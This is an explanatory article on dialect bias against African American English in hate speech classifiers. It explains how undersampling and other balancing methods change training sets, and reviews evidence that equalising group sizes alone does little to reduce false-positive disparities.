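# Undersampling to balance dialect groups, and how representation bias limits the debiasing of text classifiers

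## What do dialect bias and representation bias mean in a text classifier?

A hate speech classifier is a computer program that sorts short texts, such as tweets or comments, into categories like normal, abusive or hateful. Social media companies use these classifiers to find posts they may want to remove. Many classifiers flag harmless posts far more often when they are written in African American English (AAE), a variety of English with its own grammar and vocabulary that many African Americans speak. One common remedy is undersampling, which removes training examples from the larger dialect group until both groups are the same size. Whether this helps depends on what is wrong with the training data, and researchers use the phrase "representation bias" for two different faults.

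*Language (Technology) is Power* (2020) notes that AAE has also been called African American Vernacular English and African American Language, among other names. AAE follows its own rules. For instance, "I be tripping" describes something the speaker does habitually, and standard English has no single verb form for that meaning. Most of this research compares AAE with white-aligned English (WAE), which some papers call Standard American English.

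### From labelled tweets to a classifier

Training starts with collecting text. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (Garg, Masud and colleagues, 2022) reports that harmful posts make up no more than about 3% of tweets, so labelling a random sample would waste most of the budget. Dataset builders therefore search for tweets that contain words from lists of slurs and insults, or add such tweets to a random sample. Annotators, usually paid crowdworkers, then label each tweet. Software turns the tweets into numbers (in the simplest systems, counts of words and short phrases) and adjusts a model's weights until its predictions match the annotators' labels as closely as possible, and the model has no other source of information about what abuse is.

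Research on dialect bias often uses two Twitter datasets. The Davidson dataset, from 2017, has 24,783 tweets that its builders found using terms from Hatebase, an online dictionary of hate speech. Crowdworkers labeled 19,190 of them offensive, 1,430 hate speech and only 4,163 neither. The Founta dataset, from 2018, has about 100,000 tweets and started from a random sample, so more than half are labeled normal. The rest are labeled abusive, hateful or spam.

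If words typical of AAE appear mostly in tweets that annotators labeled offensive, training gives those words a high weight for "offensive", and the classifier becomes more likely to flag harmless tweets that contain them. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap et al., 2019) illustrates this with Perspective, a toxicity scoring service. Perspective scored "I saw him yesterday" at 6% toxic and "I saw his ass yesterday", which means the same thing to AAE speakers, at 95%.

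### How researchers decide which tweets are in AAE

Neither dataset records the dialect of a tweet. Most of these studies infer it with a model that Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016) built in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*. They took 59.2 million tweets with locations attached, sent by 2.8 million users in the United States in 2013, and looked up the census block group each tweet came from, an area of typically 600 to 3,000 people. They then averaged the racial makeup of the block groups across each user's tweets to get a rough racial profile of the places where that person tweeted.

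The model contains four word distributions, one each for the non-Hispanic black, non-Hispanic white, Hispanic and Asian populations. It assumes that a user's language tends to reflect the demographics of the user's neighbourhood, but each message has its own mixture of the four distributions. A tweet in standard English from a mostly black neighbourhood can therefore get a low AAE score. For a new tweet, the model returns four proportions that add up to one, and researchers treat the non-Hispanic black proportion as the probability that the tweet is in AAE.

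Blodgett and colleagues checked the output against known linguistic features of AAE. Of 31 spellings that reflect AAE pronunciation, 30 were more associated with the African American word distribution. The habitual "be" was about 12 times as frequent in tweets by users with high AAE scores as in tweets by users with high white-aligned scores.

A score still needs a cut-off, and here the studies diverge:

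- Sap and colleagues required more than 80% when they labelled a large reference collection of tweets.
- Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, required at least 80% and counted every other tweet as non-AAE.
- Maronikolakis, Baader and Schütze (2022), in *Analyzing Hate Speech Data along Racial, Gender and Intersectional Axes*, set the bar at 50%.
- Iftimie and Zinn (2025), in *Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques in RoBERTa-based Hate Speech Detection Models*, a report they wrote in December 2020, gave each tweet whichever of the two labels, AAE or WAE, scored higher. They describe this as consistent with Sap and Xia, although Xia and colleagues report the 80% rule.

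The choice of cut-off affects which tweets count as AAE. Blodgett and colleagues found that the three AAE grammatical constructions they searched for were most frequent in tweets scoring between 70% and 80%, possibly because the highest-scoring tweets are shorter. A strict cut-off therefore drops some of the most grammatically distinctive text, while a loose one lets in more tweets that only share some vocabulary with AAE. Two papers that both report on "AAE tweets" in the Founta dataset may cover rather different sets of tweets.

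None of these scores measures race. Many African Americans do not use AAE, or use it only in some settings, and some AAE speakers are not African American. Sap and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.21 between a tweet's AAE score and its author being African American, using tweets from people who had stated their race in a survey.

### What Sap and colleagues found

Sap and colleagues first examined the labels and found that a tweet's AAE score correlated with the "offensive" label in the Davidson dataset (r = 0.42) and the "abusive" label in the Founta dataset (r = 0.35). No single word explained these correlations, which remained when they removed each word in the vocabulary in turn, along with all tweets containing it. The exception was the weaker correlation between AAE and the "hateful" label in the Founta dataset, which fell from 0.14 to 0.05 when they removed tweets containing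 a form of the n-word that is common and often friendly in AAE.

They then trained a neural network on each dataset and tested it on tweets not used in training. Among tweets in the Davidson dataset that annotators had not labelled offensive, the classifier called 46.3% of AAE tweets offensive, compared with 9.0% of white-aligned tweets. Later papers quote this result most. On the Founta dataset, the corresponding rates for "abusive" were 26.0% and 4.5%.

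The 46% was calculated from a group that includes tweets annotators had labelled as hate speech, so it is not purely a rate for harmless tweets. The group is also small. Xia and colleagues, who split the data in the same way, counted only 49 harmless AAE tweets in their test set. With 50 to 100 tweets, chance alone can move such a rate by 10 to 14 points in either direction. That is far too little to explain the 37-point gap, but it makes the Founta figures more reliable.

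Oddly, the classifier in the Davidson results was more accurate on AAE (94.3%) than on white-aligned tweets (87.5%). A developer who compared only accuracy by dialect would have concluded that it worked better for AAE speakers.

### Three ways to measure the disparity

The puzzle goes away once the measures are written out. Let z be the dialect, y the correct label (1 for abusive, 0 for harmless) and ŷ the classifier's output (1 for flagged, 0 for not flagged). The false positive rate is the share of harmless tweets that the classifier flags:

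FPR(z) = P(ŷ = 1 | y = 0, z) = FP / (FP + TN)

FP is the number of harmless tweets it flags and TN the number it lets through. Demographic parity ignores the correct label and asks only that the classifier flag both dialects equally often:

P(ŷ = 1 | z = AAE) = P(ŷ = 1 | z = WAE)

Equal opportunity comes from Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. They defined it for the people who deserve the favourable outcome, such as borrowers who would repay a loan. In moderation the favourable outcome is being left alone, so the condition becomes:

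P(ŷ = 0 | y = 0, z = AAE) = P(ŷ = 0 | y = 0, z = WAE)

This means the groups have equal false positive rates. If the classifier must also be right equally often about each group's abusive tweets, Hardt and colleagues call the condition equalized odds. *Data Decisions and Theoretical Implications when Adversarially Learning Fair Representations* (Beutel, Chen and colleagues, 2017) defines gaps that measure departures from these conditions, and later papers report them. The parity gap is the difference between the groups in how often the classifier predicts a given label. The equality gap is the difference in how often it is right about examples with a given true label, so there is one for harmless tweets and another for abusive ones.

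Here is an invented test set with 200 tweets per dialect:

| Invented counts | AAE | WAE |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive tweets | 180 | 80 |
| Abusive tweets flagged | 171 (95%) | 68 (85%) |
| Harmless tweets | 20 | 120 |
| Harmless tweets flagged (false positive rate) | 9 (45%) | 12 (10%) |
| All tweets flagged | 180 of 200 (90%) | 80 of 200 (40%) |
| All tweets classified correctly | 182 of 200 (91%) | 176 of 200 (88%) |

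Accuracy is higher for AAE because nearly all the AAE tweets are abusive, so a classifier that flags almost all of them will usually be right. This harms the people who wrote the 20 harmless AAE tweets, which are too few to change the average much. The equality gap is 35 points for harmless tweets and 10 for abusive ones, and the parity gap is 50 points.

A perfect classifier would flag exactly the 180 abusive AAE tweets and the 80 abusive WAE tweets. Both equality gaps would fall to zero, but the parity gap would still be 50 points. Hardt and colleagues object to demographic parity because it rules out even a perfect predictor when the true label is correlated with the group. They also object that a classifier can satisfy it by making good decisions in one group and arbitrary ones in the other, as long as the totals match.

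Equal opportunity has its own weakness because it relies on the labels being correct. If an annotator has wrongly marked a harmless AAE tweet as abusive, a classifier that flags it is counted as correct, and the tweet never enters the false positive rate. Xia and colleagues therefore regard the published rates for AAE as lower bounds. Demographic parity doesn't use labels, so wrong ones cannot distort it.

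### What Davidson and colleagues found

The second early audit measured disparity on unlabeled tweets. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained a simple word-counting classifier (logistic regression) on each of five Twitter datasets, including the two described above. They ran all five classifiers on tweets from the Blodgett collection, 1.1 million from users whose language averaged at least 80% on the African American score and 14.5 million from users who met the same threshold on the white-aligned score. From each group they drew 1,000 random samples of 1,000 tweets and compared how often each classifier assigned each label.

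The classifier trained on the Davidson dataset labeled 17.3% of the AAE tweets offensive and 4.9% hate speech, compared with 6.5% and 1.9% of the white-aligned tweets. The classifier trained on the Founta dataset labeled 17.8% of the AAE tweets abusive and 11.1% hateful, compared with 8.0% and 6.1% of the white-aligned tweets. With classifiers trained on the other three datasets, AAE tweets were 1.4 to 2 times as likely as white-aligned ones to be labeled "harassment" or "sexism". The pattern vanished or reversed only for "racism", a label that the classifiers almost never assigned.

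These differences in flag rates would count as bias only if the two groups of tweets contained similar amounts of real abuse. Sap and colleagues state that assumption for their own tests. Davidson and colleagues examined it by comparing only tweets that contained the same word, either the AAE form of the n-word or "b\*tch". Most of the gaps shrank and a few reversed. Among tweets containing the n-word, the classifier trained on the Davidson dataset labeled 57.8% of AAE tweets and 64.5% of white-aligned tweets as hate speech, and 41.8% and 34.7% as offensive. It therefore flagged over 99% of the tweets in both groups.

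Those two words can explain only part of the disparity. They appeared in about 2.3% and 1.7% of the AAE tweets, and less often in the white-aligned ones, so together they can account for at most three or four points of the roughly 14-point difference in how often that classifier flagged the two groups. Davidson and colleagues suspect that other keywords and innocuous features of AAE also contribute. They also note a possible circularity, since the Blodgett model may infer dialect partly from the same words that the classifiers treat as abusive. Sap and colleagues avoided that problem in a further test by using self-reported race. Their classifier gave the "offensive" label an average probability of 20.0% for tweets by African American authors and 13.5% for tweets by white authors, a smaller gap than the one by dialect.

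Both audits used models that the field has since replaced, but newer models also show the disparity. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, found that a widely used toxicity model built on a newer architecture rated AAE 1.8 times as toxic as standard English on average. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports a related preference for standard English in six current language models.

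### Two meanings of representation bias

In the general literature on data, representation bias means that training data under-represents part of the target population, so that a model generalises poorly to that part (Shahbazi, Lin and colleagues, 2021, *Representation Bias in Data*). Language identification, the task of working out which language a text is in, provides an example of the harm. Blodgett and colleagues ran a popular language identification tool, whose training text included sources such as Wikipedia, on their tweets. It classified 13.2% of the AAE tweets as not English, against 7.6% of the white-aligned ones, and nearly all of those they checked by hand were English. They attribute the errors to spellings and words that are rare in the standard text such tools are trained on.

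Label skew is a different fault. Here the dialects differ in their mix of labels, however many examples each has. Maronikolakis and colleagues counted both things in three datasets, the third being HateXplain, a collection of posts from Twitter and the social network Gab:

| Dataset | AAE texts | Standard English texts | Neutral share, AAE | Neutral share, standard English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
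| Davidson | 8,099 | 3,534 | 2.8% | 51.8% |
| Founta | 4,177 | 43,330 | 13.2% | 80.5% |
| HateXplain | 1,103 | 10,368 | 45.6% | 38.3% |

Under-representation concerns P(z), the share of each dialect in the data, and label skew concerns P(y | z), the mix of labels within each dialect. A dataset can have either problem or both. AAE is the larger group in the Davidson dataset, but hardly any of it is neutral. In HateXplain, AAE is scarce, but its share of neutral posts is slightly higher than that of standard English. The Founta dataset both under-represents AAE and skews its labels away from neutral.

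Label skew makes dialect itself a useful clue for the classifier. In the Davidson dataset, the odds that a tweet is offensive or hateful are about 35 to 1 for AAE and slightly below even for standard English. By Bayes' rule, a model that recognised the dialect perfectly and used it to minimise its errors would need about 37 times as much evidence of harmlessness from the rest of an AAE tweet as from a standard English one before classifying it as harmless. This would hold even if every label were right. Xia and colleagues make the general point that perfect annotation would not stop a model from learning a spurious link between AAE and abuse.

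Annotation bias is systematic error in the labels, such as crowdworkers marking harmless AAE as offensive. It probably affects these datasets, since annotators in an experiment by Sap and colleagues called fewer AAE tweets offensive when they knew the likely dialect. Label skew can come from annotation bias or from how the tweets were collected. Davidson and colleagues argue that the Hatebase search behind the Davidson dataset pulled in too much AAE because a few of its keywords were common among AAE speakers, and tweets found by such keywords are the most likely to be labeled offensive. The counts in the table are not enough to distinguish these causes.

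Iftimie and Zinn use "representation bias" to mean label skew, where the distribution of hate speech labels differs between dialects. The training set they describe as having representation bias already contains as many AAE tweets as WAE tweets, so AAE is not under-represented relative to WAE by the definition of Shahbazi and colleagues. Iftimie and Zinn's other training set, "without representation bias", has the same mix of labels in both dialects. The labels in both sets come from the same crowdworkers, so any annotation bias remains in both.

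## What does undersampling do to a training set?

Iftimie and Zinn made both of their training sets by undersampling the Founta data, deleting WAE tweets and keeping all the AAE tweets. The first set only equalises the number of tweets in each dialect, so it keeps the label skew that the second set removes.

### The procedure

*An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) describes undersampling in two steps. It first sorts the training examples into groups, then draws uniformly at random from each group as many examples as the smallest group contains. These examples form the new training set, which keeps all of the smallest group and reduces the others to the same size.

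Researchers usually don't undersample the test data. Iftimie and Zinn split off their test tweets before deleting anything, and Yalcin, Ozturk and colleagues (2025) kept their test set at its original proportions in *Fair for a few*, a paper on bank fraud. A classifier may therefore be trained on one mix of labels and tested on a very different one.

The researcher decides what counts as a group, and this choice produces the three kinds of balance:

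- For group balance, each dialect is one group, whatever the labels of its tweets.
- For within-class balance, the researcher runs the procedure separately inside each target label, comparing neutral AAE tweets only with neutral WAE tweets, and so on.
- For joint balance, every combination of dialect and label is a group of its own. Two dialects and three labels make six.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *fairlib*, describe an open-source toolkit that includes all three as ready-made options.

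### The formulas

Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Balancing out Bias*, wrote the three kinds of balance as training objectives. Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a number that grows as the predictions move away from the labels. Let n be the number of training examples, n(y) the number with label y, n(z) the number in dialect z, and n(y,z) the number with both. L(y,z) is the average loss over the examples in that combination. Ordinary training minimises

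Loss = Σ [n(y,z) / n] · L(y,z)

where the sum runs over all the combinations, so each one counts in proportion to its size. With two dialects and three labels, the balanced versions are:

Group balance: Loss = 1/2 · Σ [n(y,z) / n(z)] · L(y,z)

Within-class balance: Loss = 1/2 · Σ [n(y) / n] · L(y,z)

Joint balance: Loss = 1/6 · Σ L(y,z)

In the group balance formula, the fraction n(y,z) / n(z) is P(y | z), so any label skew within a dialect group carries over into the balanced objective. Han, Baldwin and Cohn likewise say that this objective does not explicitly capture the correlation between group and label. In the other two formulas, the weight does not depend on z, so the two dialects count equally under every label.

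A researcher can meet any of these objectives by deleting or reweighting examples. When deleting examples, Han, Baldwin and Cohn draw without replacement, so no tweet appears twice.

### The Founta data, balanced four ways

The counts that Maronikolakis and colleagues published for the Founta dataset show how much the results can differ. Of the 43,330 WAE tweets, 14.6% are offensive and 4.9% hateful, compared with 69.2% and 17.6% of the 4,177 AAE tweets. The rest are neutral. The paper uses "neutral" and "offensive" for the dataset's "normal" and "abusive" labels. The table has four balanced versions rather than three because there are two ways to balance within classes.

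| Training set | AAE: neutral / offensive / hateful | WAE: neutral / offensive / hateful | Tweets kept | Share not neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 551 / 2,890 / 735 | 34,881 / 6,326 / 2,123 | 47,507 | 25% |
| Group balance | 551 / 2,890 / 735 | 3,362 / 610 / 205 | 8,354 (18%) | 53% |
| Within-class balance, every AAE tweet kept | 551 / 2,890 / 735 | 551 / 2,890 / 735 | 8,354 (18%) | 87% |
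| Within-class balance, original label ratio kept | 551 / 143 / 44 | 551 / 143 / 44 | about 1,480 (3%) | 25% |
| Joint balance | 551 / 551 / 551 | 551 / 551 / 551 | about 3,300 (7%) | 67% |

These figures are calculated from percentages rounded to one decimal place, so the true number of neutral AAE tweets could be anywhere from 549 to 553, not exactly 551. This could change the last two totals by up to about a dozen tweets.

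#### Group balance

Group balance deletes about 90% of the WAE tweets (39,153). It selects tweets at random, regardless of label, so the label mix of the remaining WAE tweets differs from the original only by sampling error, about a percentage point. When Maronikolakis and colleagues balanced the Davidson dataset by dialect and gender, they avoided this error by preserving the original label distributions during sampling.

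The odds that a tweet is offensive or hateful are about 27 times as high for AAE as for WAE, both before and after the deletion. But the deletion increases how much a model can gain by exploiting this difference, because it raises AAE's share of the training set from 9% to half. On the original data, a rule that labels every AAE tweet non-neutral and every WAE tweet neutral is right 81% of the time, 6.5 points better than labeling everything neutral. On the group-balanced data, the rule is right 84% of the time and the best constant guess is right 53% of the time, an advantage of about 30 points.

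Equalizing the group sizes has therefore made dialect a better shortcut for predicting the label in this training set. *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* (Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues, 2024) states that, in general, balancing the groups alone does not make the label independent of the group. It does address under-representation, since AAE tweets now make up half of the training set.

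#### Within-class balance

A training set is balanced within each class exactly when the two dialects have the same number of tweets and the same label mix. If the dialects have equal numbers of tweets under every label, their totals are also equal, and dividing each count by that total gives the same label mix. Conversely, if both dialects have m tweets and a share p of each carries a given label, then both have m × p tweets with that label. On such a training set, the crude dialect rule does no better than a constant guess.

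The method comes from work on images. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, wanted men and women to appear equally often with each labelled object or activity. They allowed some tolerance, which they called α. For every label y, the counts of men, #(m,y), and women, #(w,y), had to satisfy

1/α < #(m,y) / #(w,y) < α

They treat α = 1 as exact balance, and larger values keep more data. In COCO, a collection of photographs labelled with the objects in them, they started with 16,225 images of men and 6,601 of women. At α = 3 they kept 10,876 and 6,598, and at α = 1 only 3,078 of each. The drop is steep partly because a photograph can contain several objects, and deleting it to fix the balance for one object changes the balance for the others. They had to go through the objects repeatedly until all met the condition. Each tweet in the Founta data has only one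 label, so a single pass is enough.

When applied to the Founta data with exact balance, this rule keeps every AAE tweet, because AAE is the smaller group under all three labels. The total is 8,354 tweets, the same as for group balance. However, the rule gives WAE the same label mix as AAE. It deletes 98% of the neutral WAE tweets and raises the offensive or hateful share of the training set from 25% to 87%.

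Iftimie and Zinn built their second training set in this way, since they deleted only WAE tweets. Comparing their two sets therefore involves two changes at once. The label skew disappears, and the overall share of non-neutral tweets rises as well, from 53% to 87% on the counts used here. (Their own counts will differ somewhat, because they also kept the dataset's spam label.)

The within-class formula of Han, Baldwin and Cohn uses the weight n(y) / n to keep each label at its original share of the data. They treat the procedure of Wang and colleagues as equivalent, and both do give the same balance between groups within each label. But deleting examples label by label can also change how common each label is, as it does in the Founta data.

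*Systematic Evaluation of Predictive Fairness* (Han, Shen and colleagues, 2022) defines undersampling in line with the formula, as balancing the groups within each label "while preserving the original target class ratio". Undersampling this way removes most of the Founta data. Neutral tweets must make up 75% of the new set and half of them must be AAE, but only 551 neutral AAE tweets exist, so the whole set can contain at most about 1,480 tweets. The number of AAE tweets falls from 4,177 to about 740, although AAE was already the scarce dialect.

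Much of that loss comes from requiring equal group sizes, which aren't needed to give the groups identical label mixes. Schrouff and colleagues define a balanced distribution in which label and group are independent while each keeps its original overall frequencies. (They call it joint balance, a term that has a different meaning here.) Removing label skew from the Founta data with the fewest deletions would mean keeping all 43,330 WAE tweets and deleting offensive and hateful AAE tweets until AAE was also 80.5% neutral. That would preserve about 44,000 tweets, or 93% of the data. But only about 685 of them would be AAE, less than 2% of the training set, so AAE would be far more under-represented than before.

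Han, Baldwin and Cohn also propose their own, narrower objective. With two labels, it balances the groups only within the favourable one, here "neutral", and leaves the weights under the other label unchanged. Merging the offensive and hateful labels and applying this objective to the Founta counts would make neutral tweets 83% of the weight for AAE and 68% for WAE, which reverses the original skew. With more than two labels, they balance the groups within each label in turn, which gives the within-class formula.

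#### Joint balance

Joint balance cuts each of the six combinations of dialect and label to 551 tweets. It removes label skew and makes the three labels equally common, so hateful tweets rise from 6% of the data to a third. A developer who mainly wants to catch rare hateful posts may want this, but treating the dialects equally does not require it. If the labels are equally common to start with, joint balance and within-class balance are the same.

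### When one combination is nearly empty

The number of examples that survive can be worked out in advance from the counts. With two groups, the totals are:

- Group balance: 2 × the size of the smaller group
- Within-class balance, keeping all it can: 2 × the smaller group's count under each label, added up over the labels
- Within-class balance, original label ratio: 2 × n × the smallest value of n(y,z) / n(y)
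- Joint balance: the number of combinations × the size of the smallest one

In the last two, the rarest combination limits the size of the whole dataset. With joint balance, each neutral AAE tweet in the Founta data allows five others to be kept. If a stricter dialect cut-off reclassified 100 of those 551 tweets, the training set would lose 600 tweets.

Undersampling can discard most of even a large dataset. Han, Baldwin and Cohn also tested these methods on about 257,000 online biographies, each labelled with the person's gender and one of 28 occupations. Group balance kept 237,000 of them, since men and women were fairly even overall. Joint balance kept only 5,000, because it cuts every combination of occupation and gender to the size of the smallest. *Systematic Evaluation of Predictive Fairness* reports just 88 female rappers in the training set, and 88 biographies for each of the 56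 combinations makes 4,928.

Balancing men and women within each occupation while preserving the original mix of occupations kept 37,000 biographies. Dietitians set the limit, because only 183 of the 2,567 were men. Balancing them meant keeping 366, or 14%, so every other occupation also had to shrink to 14% of its original size. Professors, for example, fell from nearly 77,000 to about 11,000. Balancing each occupation separately, without preserving the mix, would have kept about 192,000 biographies.

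Which of the last two methods discards more data depends on the dataset. Joint balance discards the most data from the biographies, because it cuts every occupation to the level of the rarest combination. Preserving the label ratio discards more of the Founta tweets, because the scarce combination belongs to the most common label and all the rarer labels have to shrink in proportion.

The fraud data that Yalcin and colleagues used is even more imbalanced. Of 900,000 training records, only 1,332 were fraud cases involving customers aged 50 or over. Equalising the four combinations of age group and fraud label therefore leaves 5,328 records, or 0.6% of the original set. *Systematic Evaluation of Predictive Fairness* points out that if a combination has no examples, joint balance leaves an empty training set. The researcher then has to merge labels, collect more data or choose another method.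 The number of records deleted doesn't determine how much accuracy a model loses, since some of them may have added little.

### Adding a second attribute

Balancing dialect and gender separately does not balance their combinations. A training set of 50 AAE tweets by men and 50 WAE tweets by women has equal numbers of each dialect and gender, but no AAE tweets by women. Subramanian, Han and colleagues (2021) warn in *Evaluating Debiasing Techniques for Intersectional Biases* that classifiers can similarly be fair to each group separately but unfair to people who belong to two of them.

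Balancing every combination solves this, but the number of combinations grows quickly. With k two-valued attributes there are 2^k groups, and three target labels make 3 × 2^k combinations. Dialect alone gives 6, dialect and gender give 12, and four attributes give 48.

Maronikolakis and colleagues also inferred gender for the Founta tweets, using a classifier and accepting only predictions with at least 80% confidence. This classed 971 AAE tweets as masculine and 787 as feminine, so more than half of the AAE tweets have no gender label and drop out before any balancing. Of the 787 feminine tweets, 8.8% are hateful, or about 69. Hateful feminine AAE is therefore the scarcest combination, whereas neutral AAE was the scarcest when balancing by dialect alone. Balancing jointly over dialect, gender and label would keep about 69 tweets from each of the 12 combinations, or roughly 830 of the original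 47,507.

The hate speech dataset that Subramanian and colleagues used records each author's gender, age, location and race. It has 23,000 training tweets and two target labels, which makes 32 combinations of attributes and label, with an average of about 720 tweets each. Balancing them jointly would cut every combination to the size of the smallest. *Systematic Evaluation of Predictive Fairness* therefore cautions that resampling may be unsuitable when several attributes matter at once. It extends the warning to reweighting, which keeps every example but still relies on the few in the rarest combinations.

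## Does equalising the number of examples per dialect reduce the disparity?

In experiments that test it directly, equalising the number of examples per dialect has done little by itself to reduce the disparity. The best evidence comes from predicting whether a tweet is happy or sad, where researchers can choose the mix of labels while keeping the two dialects equal in size. The hate speech experiments are fewer and harder to interpret, but they also suggest little benefit. In some other fields, adding examples of a group has helped because the model had seen too few to handle that group well.

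### Equal groups with skewed labels

The sentiment dataset, Moji, consists of AAE and WAE tweets from the Blodgett collection. Each tweet's label, happy or sad, comes from the emoji its author used, and the classifier has to predict it from the rest of the text. Half of the 100,000 training tweets are AAE and half are happy, but researchers deliberately skewed the data so that 80% of the happy tweets are AAE and 80% of the sad ones are WAE. The dataset is still in use, for example in *Fair Text Classification via Transferable Representations* (2025).

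Han, Baldwin and Cohn point out that balancing the groups makes no difference on Moji, because they are already equal in size. An ordinary classifier trained on Moji therefore shows how much disparity remains when the groups are balanced. Dialect is still a strong predictor of sentiment in the training set, where a rule that labelled every AAE tweet happy and every WAE tweet sad would be correct for about 80% of tweets. The same rule would be correct for only half of the test set, which has 2,000 tweets from each of the four combinations of dialect and sentiment.

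A pretrained model called DeepMoji converted each tweet into 2,304 numbers. A small neural network trained on those numbers classified 71.6% of the test tweets correctly, with an equality gap of 31.0 points between the dialects. Balancing the dialects within each label reduced the gap, but most of it remained. Undersampling cut every combination of dialect and label to 10,000 tweets, which discarded 60% of the data, and reduced the gap to 23.2 points. Reweighting reduced it to 21.5 points.

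The 31.0 figure is probably the gap for only one of the two labels. In *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training* (2021), the same three researchers reported a standard Moji model with the same accuracy and gaps of 31.8 points in true positive rates and 48.4 in true negative rates. The later paper's stated method, taking the root mean square of the two gaps, would give 41 points.

*Systematic Evaluation of Predictive Fairness* reports a combined gap of 39.2 points for the plain model and 13.1 after within-class undersampling, a much larger improvement. Accuracy also rose, from 72.5% to 75.9%. The two papers used the same encoder, but they trained the plain model at learning rates that differed by a factor of 100 and chose the final model by different rules. Both papers found that within-class balance helps, but these differences make the size of the benefit uncertain. With group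 balance alone, the gap is somewhere between 30 and 40 points.

### Changing the skew while the groups stay equal

A more informative test varies the label skew and holds everything else still. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, kept 50,000 tweets in each dialect and 50,000 with each sentiment, and changed only the share of happy tweets that were AAE. The share of sad tweets that were WAE changed with it. Subramanian, Rahimi and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness-aware Class Imbalanced Learning*, repeated the design. These are the results for classifiers with no debiasing:

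| AAE share of happy tweets | Gap (Ravfogel) | Accuracy (Ravfogel) | Gap (Subramanian) | F-score (Subramanian) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 19 | 76 | 13 | 76 |
| 60% | 29 | 78 | 21 | 76 |
| 70% | 38 | 81 | 30 | 74 |
| 80% | 45 | 84 | 39 | 72 |

The gaps are in percentage points. Each gap from Subramanian and colleagues is the average of the gaps in true positive and true negative rates. The F-score measures performance, giving both labels equal weight.

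Every row has equal numbers of AAE and WAE tweets, so group size cannot account for any of the difference between the first row and the last, where the gap is two to three times as large.

The two performance columns move in opposite directions. Subramanian and colleagues tested on tweets without skew, where relying on dialect doesn't help. The rising accuracy in the other experiment suggests that its test tweets had the same skew as its training tweets. If a developer takes test data from the same skewed source as the training data, a classifier could appear to improve while becoming less fair.

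*Systematic Evaluation of Predictive Fairness* extended the range in the other direction, from 80% down to 20%. At 20%, most of the happy tweets are WAE and most of the sad ones AAE, so the stereotype is reversed. The test set stayed the same. The plain model's accuracy and fairness varied greatly with the skew, while nearly all the debiasing methods gave steady results. Undersampling is almost guaranteed to do so, because it turns every version of the data into the same balanced mix.

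The plain model was less fair at 50% than at 40%, but it should have been fairest at 50% if label skew were the only source of disparity. This suggests that the classifier is slightly biased towards predicting "happy" for AAE, or "sad" for WAE, even when the training labels are not skewed, and that a mild label skew in the opposite direction partly offsets this bias.

Han, Baldwin and Cohn had already tried using this deliberately. When they undersampled to 40% instead of 50%, the gap fell from 23.2 to 11.8 points, at almost the same accuracy. With reweighting, it fell from 21.5 to 11.3. They call these experiments preliminary and singled out 40% because it gave the best test results, so part of the improvement may be due to chance. The result doesn't show that 40% would be right for another dataset.

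*Balancing the Scales* (2024) found a similar asymmetry in a different kind of model, which learns from rewards for correct answers. Its fairness was also lopsided at the 50% ratio, which the paper attributes to a "residual representation bias" in the data. An ordinary supervised classifier in the same experiment was mostly stable across the ratios, but all the models tested used weights meant to offset the skew.

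None of these papers establishes where the remaining disparity comes from. One possible source is the fixed encoder, DeepMoji. In *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training*, a second classifier could identify a tweet's dialect from the encoder's output 92% of the time, and balancing the 100,000 Moji tweets does not change the 1.2 billion tweets on which DeepMoji was pretrained. Removing label skew did not eliminate the disparity either. When *Systematic Evaluation of Predictive Fairness* gave both dialects identical label mixes and varied only the overall share of happy tweets, every method still had a gap of roughly 10 to 18 points.

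### Balancing the Davidson data

The Moji dataset is artificially skewed and contains no hate speech. Maronikolakis and colleagues tested balancing on the Davidson tweets, where AAE outnumbers WAE by more than two to one. If classifiers flagged AAE because they had seen too little of it, those trained on this dataset should have been relatively unlikely to flag it.

They built a balanced training set with 3,000 tweets in each dialect and 1,750 from each gender, and compared it with a random sample of the same size. Both sets preserved the original label distributions. (The balanced set also includes 8,000 tweets without dialect or gender labels, which the paper calls neutral. The whole dataset has only about half that many tweets with the neutral label, so unless the extra tweets came from elsewhere, the word must refer to demographics.) They then fine-tuned BERT, a language model that Google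 released in 2018, on each set. The table gives the share of tweets in each group that are offensive or hateful, first according to the annotators and then according to the two classifiers:

| Group | Annotators' labels | Classifier, random sample | Classifier, balanced set |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAE | 97.2% | 95.1% | 95.7% |
| WAE | 48.2% | 46.9% | 45.7% |
| Masculine | 67.8% | 66.2% | 74.7% |
| Feminine | 72.3% | 72.3% | 74.6% |

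Balancing did not reduce the disparity between the dialects. The share of AAE tweets predicted to be offensive but not hateful rose from 94.1% to 95.1%, while the share for WAE fell from 40.5% to 39.2%. These shifts are too small to count as a worsening, especially since the published percentages for AAE after balancing add up to 101. Both classifiers closely reproduced each dialect's mix of labels, which the sampling had not changed.

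The gender gap did close, from about six points to almost nothing, mainly because the classifier flagged more masculine tweets. It treated neither group more leniently. It is also doubtful that equalising the numbers closed the gap, because the dataset already had 2,716 masculine and 2,338 feminine tweets, with fairly similar label mixes, and the experiment changed the balance of dialect and gender together.

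A more basic limitation is that the experiment compares only how often the classifier flags each dialect, not whether the flags are correct. A classifier that matched the annotators' labels perfectly would still flag 97% of AAE tweets. The result rules out scarcity as the explanation for the high flag rate, but it doesn't show how the classifier labelled the few harmless AAE tweets. Maronikolakis and colleagues suspect that balancing failed for dialect because the annotation was biased.

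In the Founta data, by contrast, AAE starts as the smaller group. After Iftimie and Zinn equalised the group sizes, their plain classifier still had a false positive rate for "abusive" of 8.9% on AAE and 4.5% on WAE. Giving the dialects the same label mix did not help (10.7% and 4.9%), which conflicts with the Moji result. One difference between the datasets is that Moji's sentiment labels come from the writers' own emoji, while crowdworkers labelled the Founta data.

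### When the number of examples does matter

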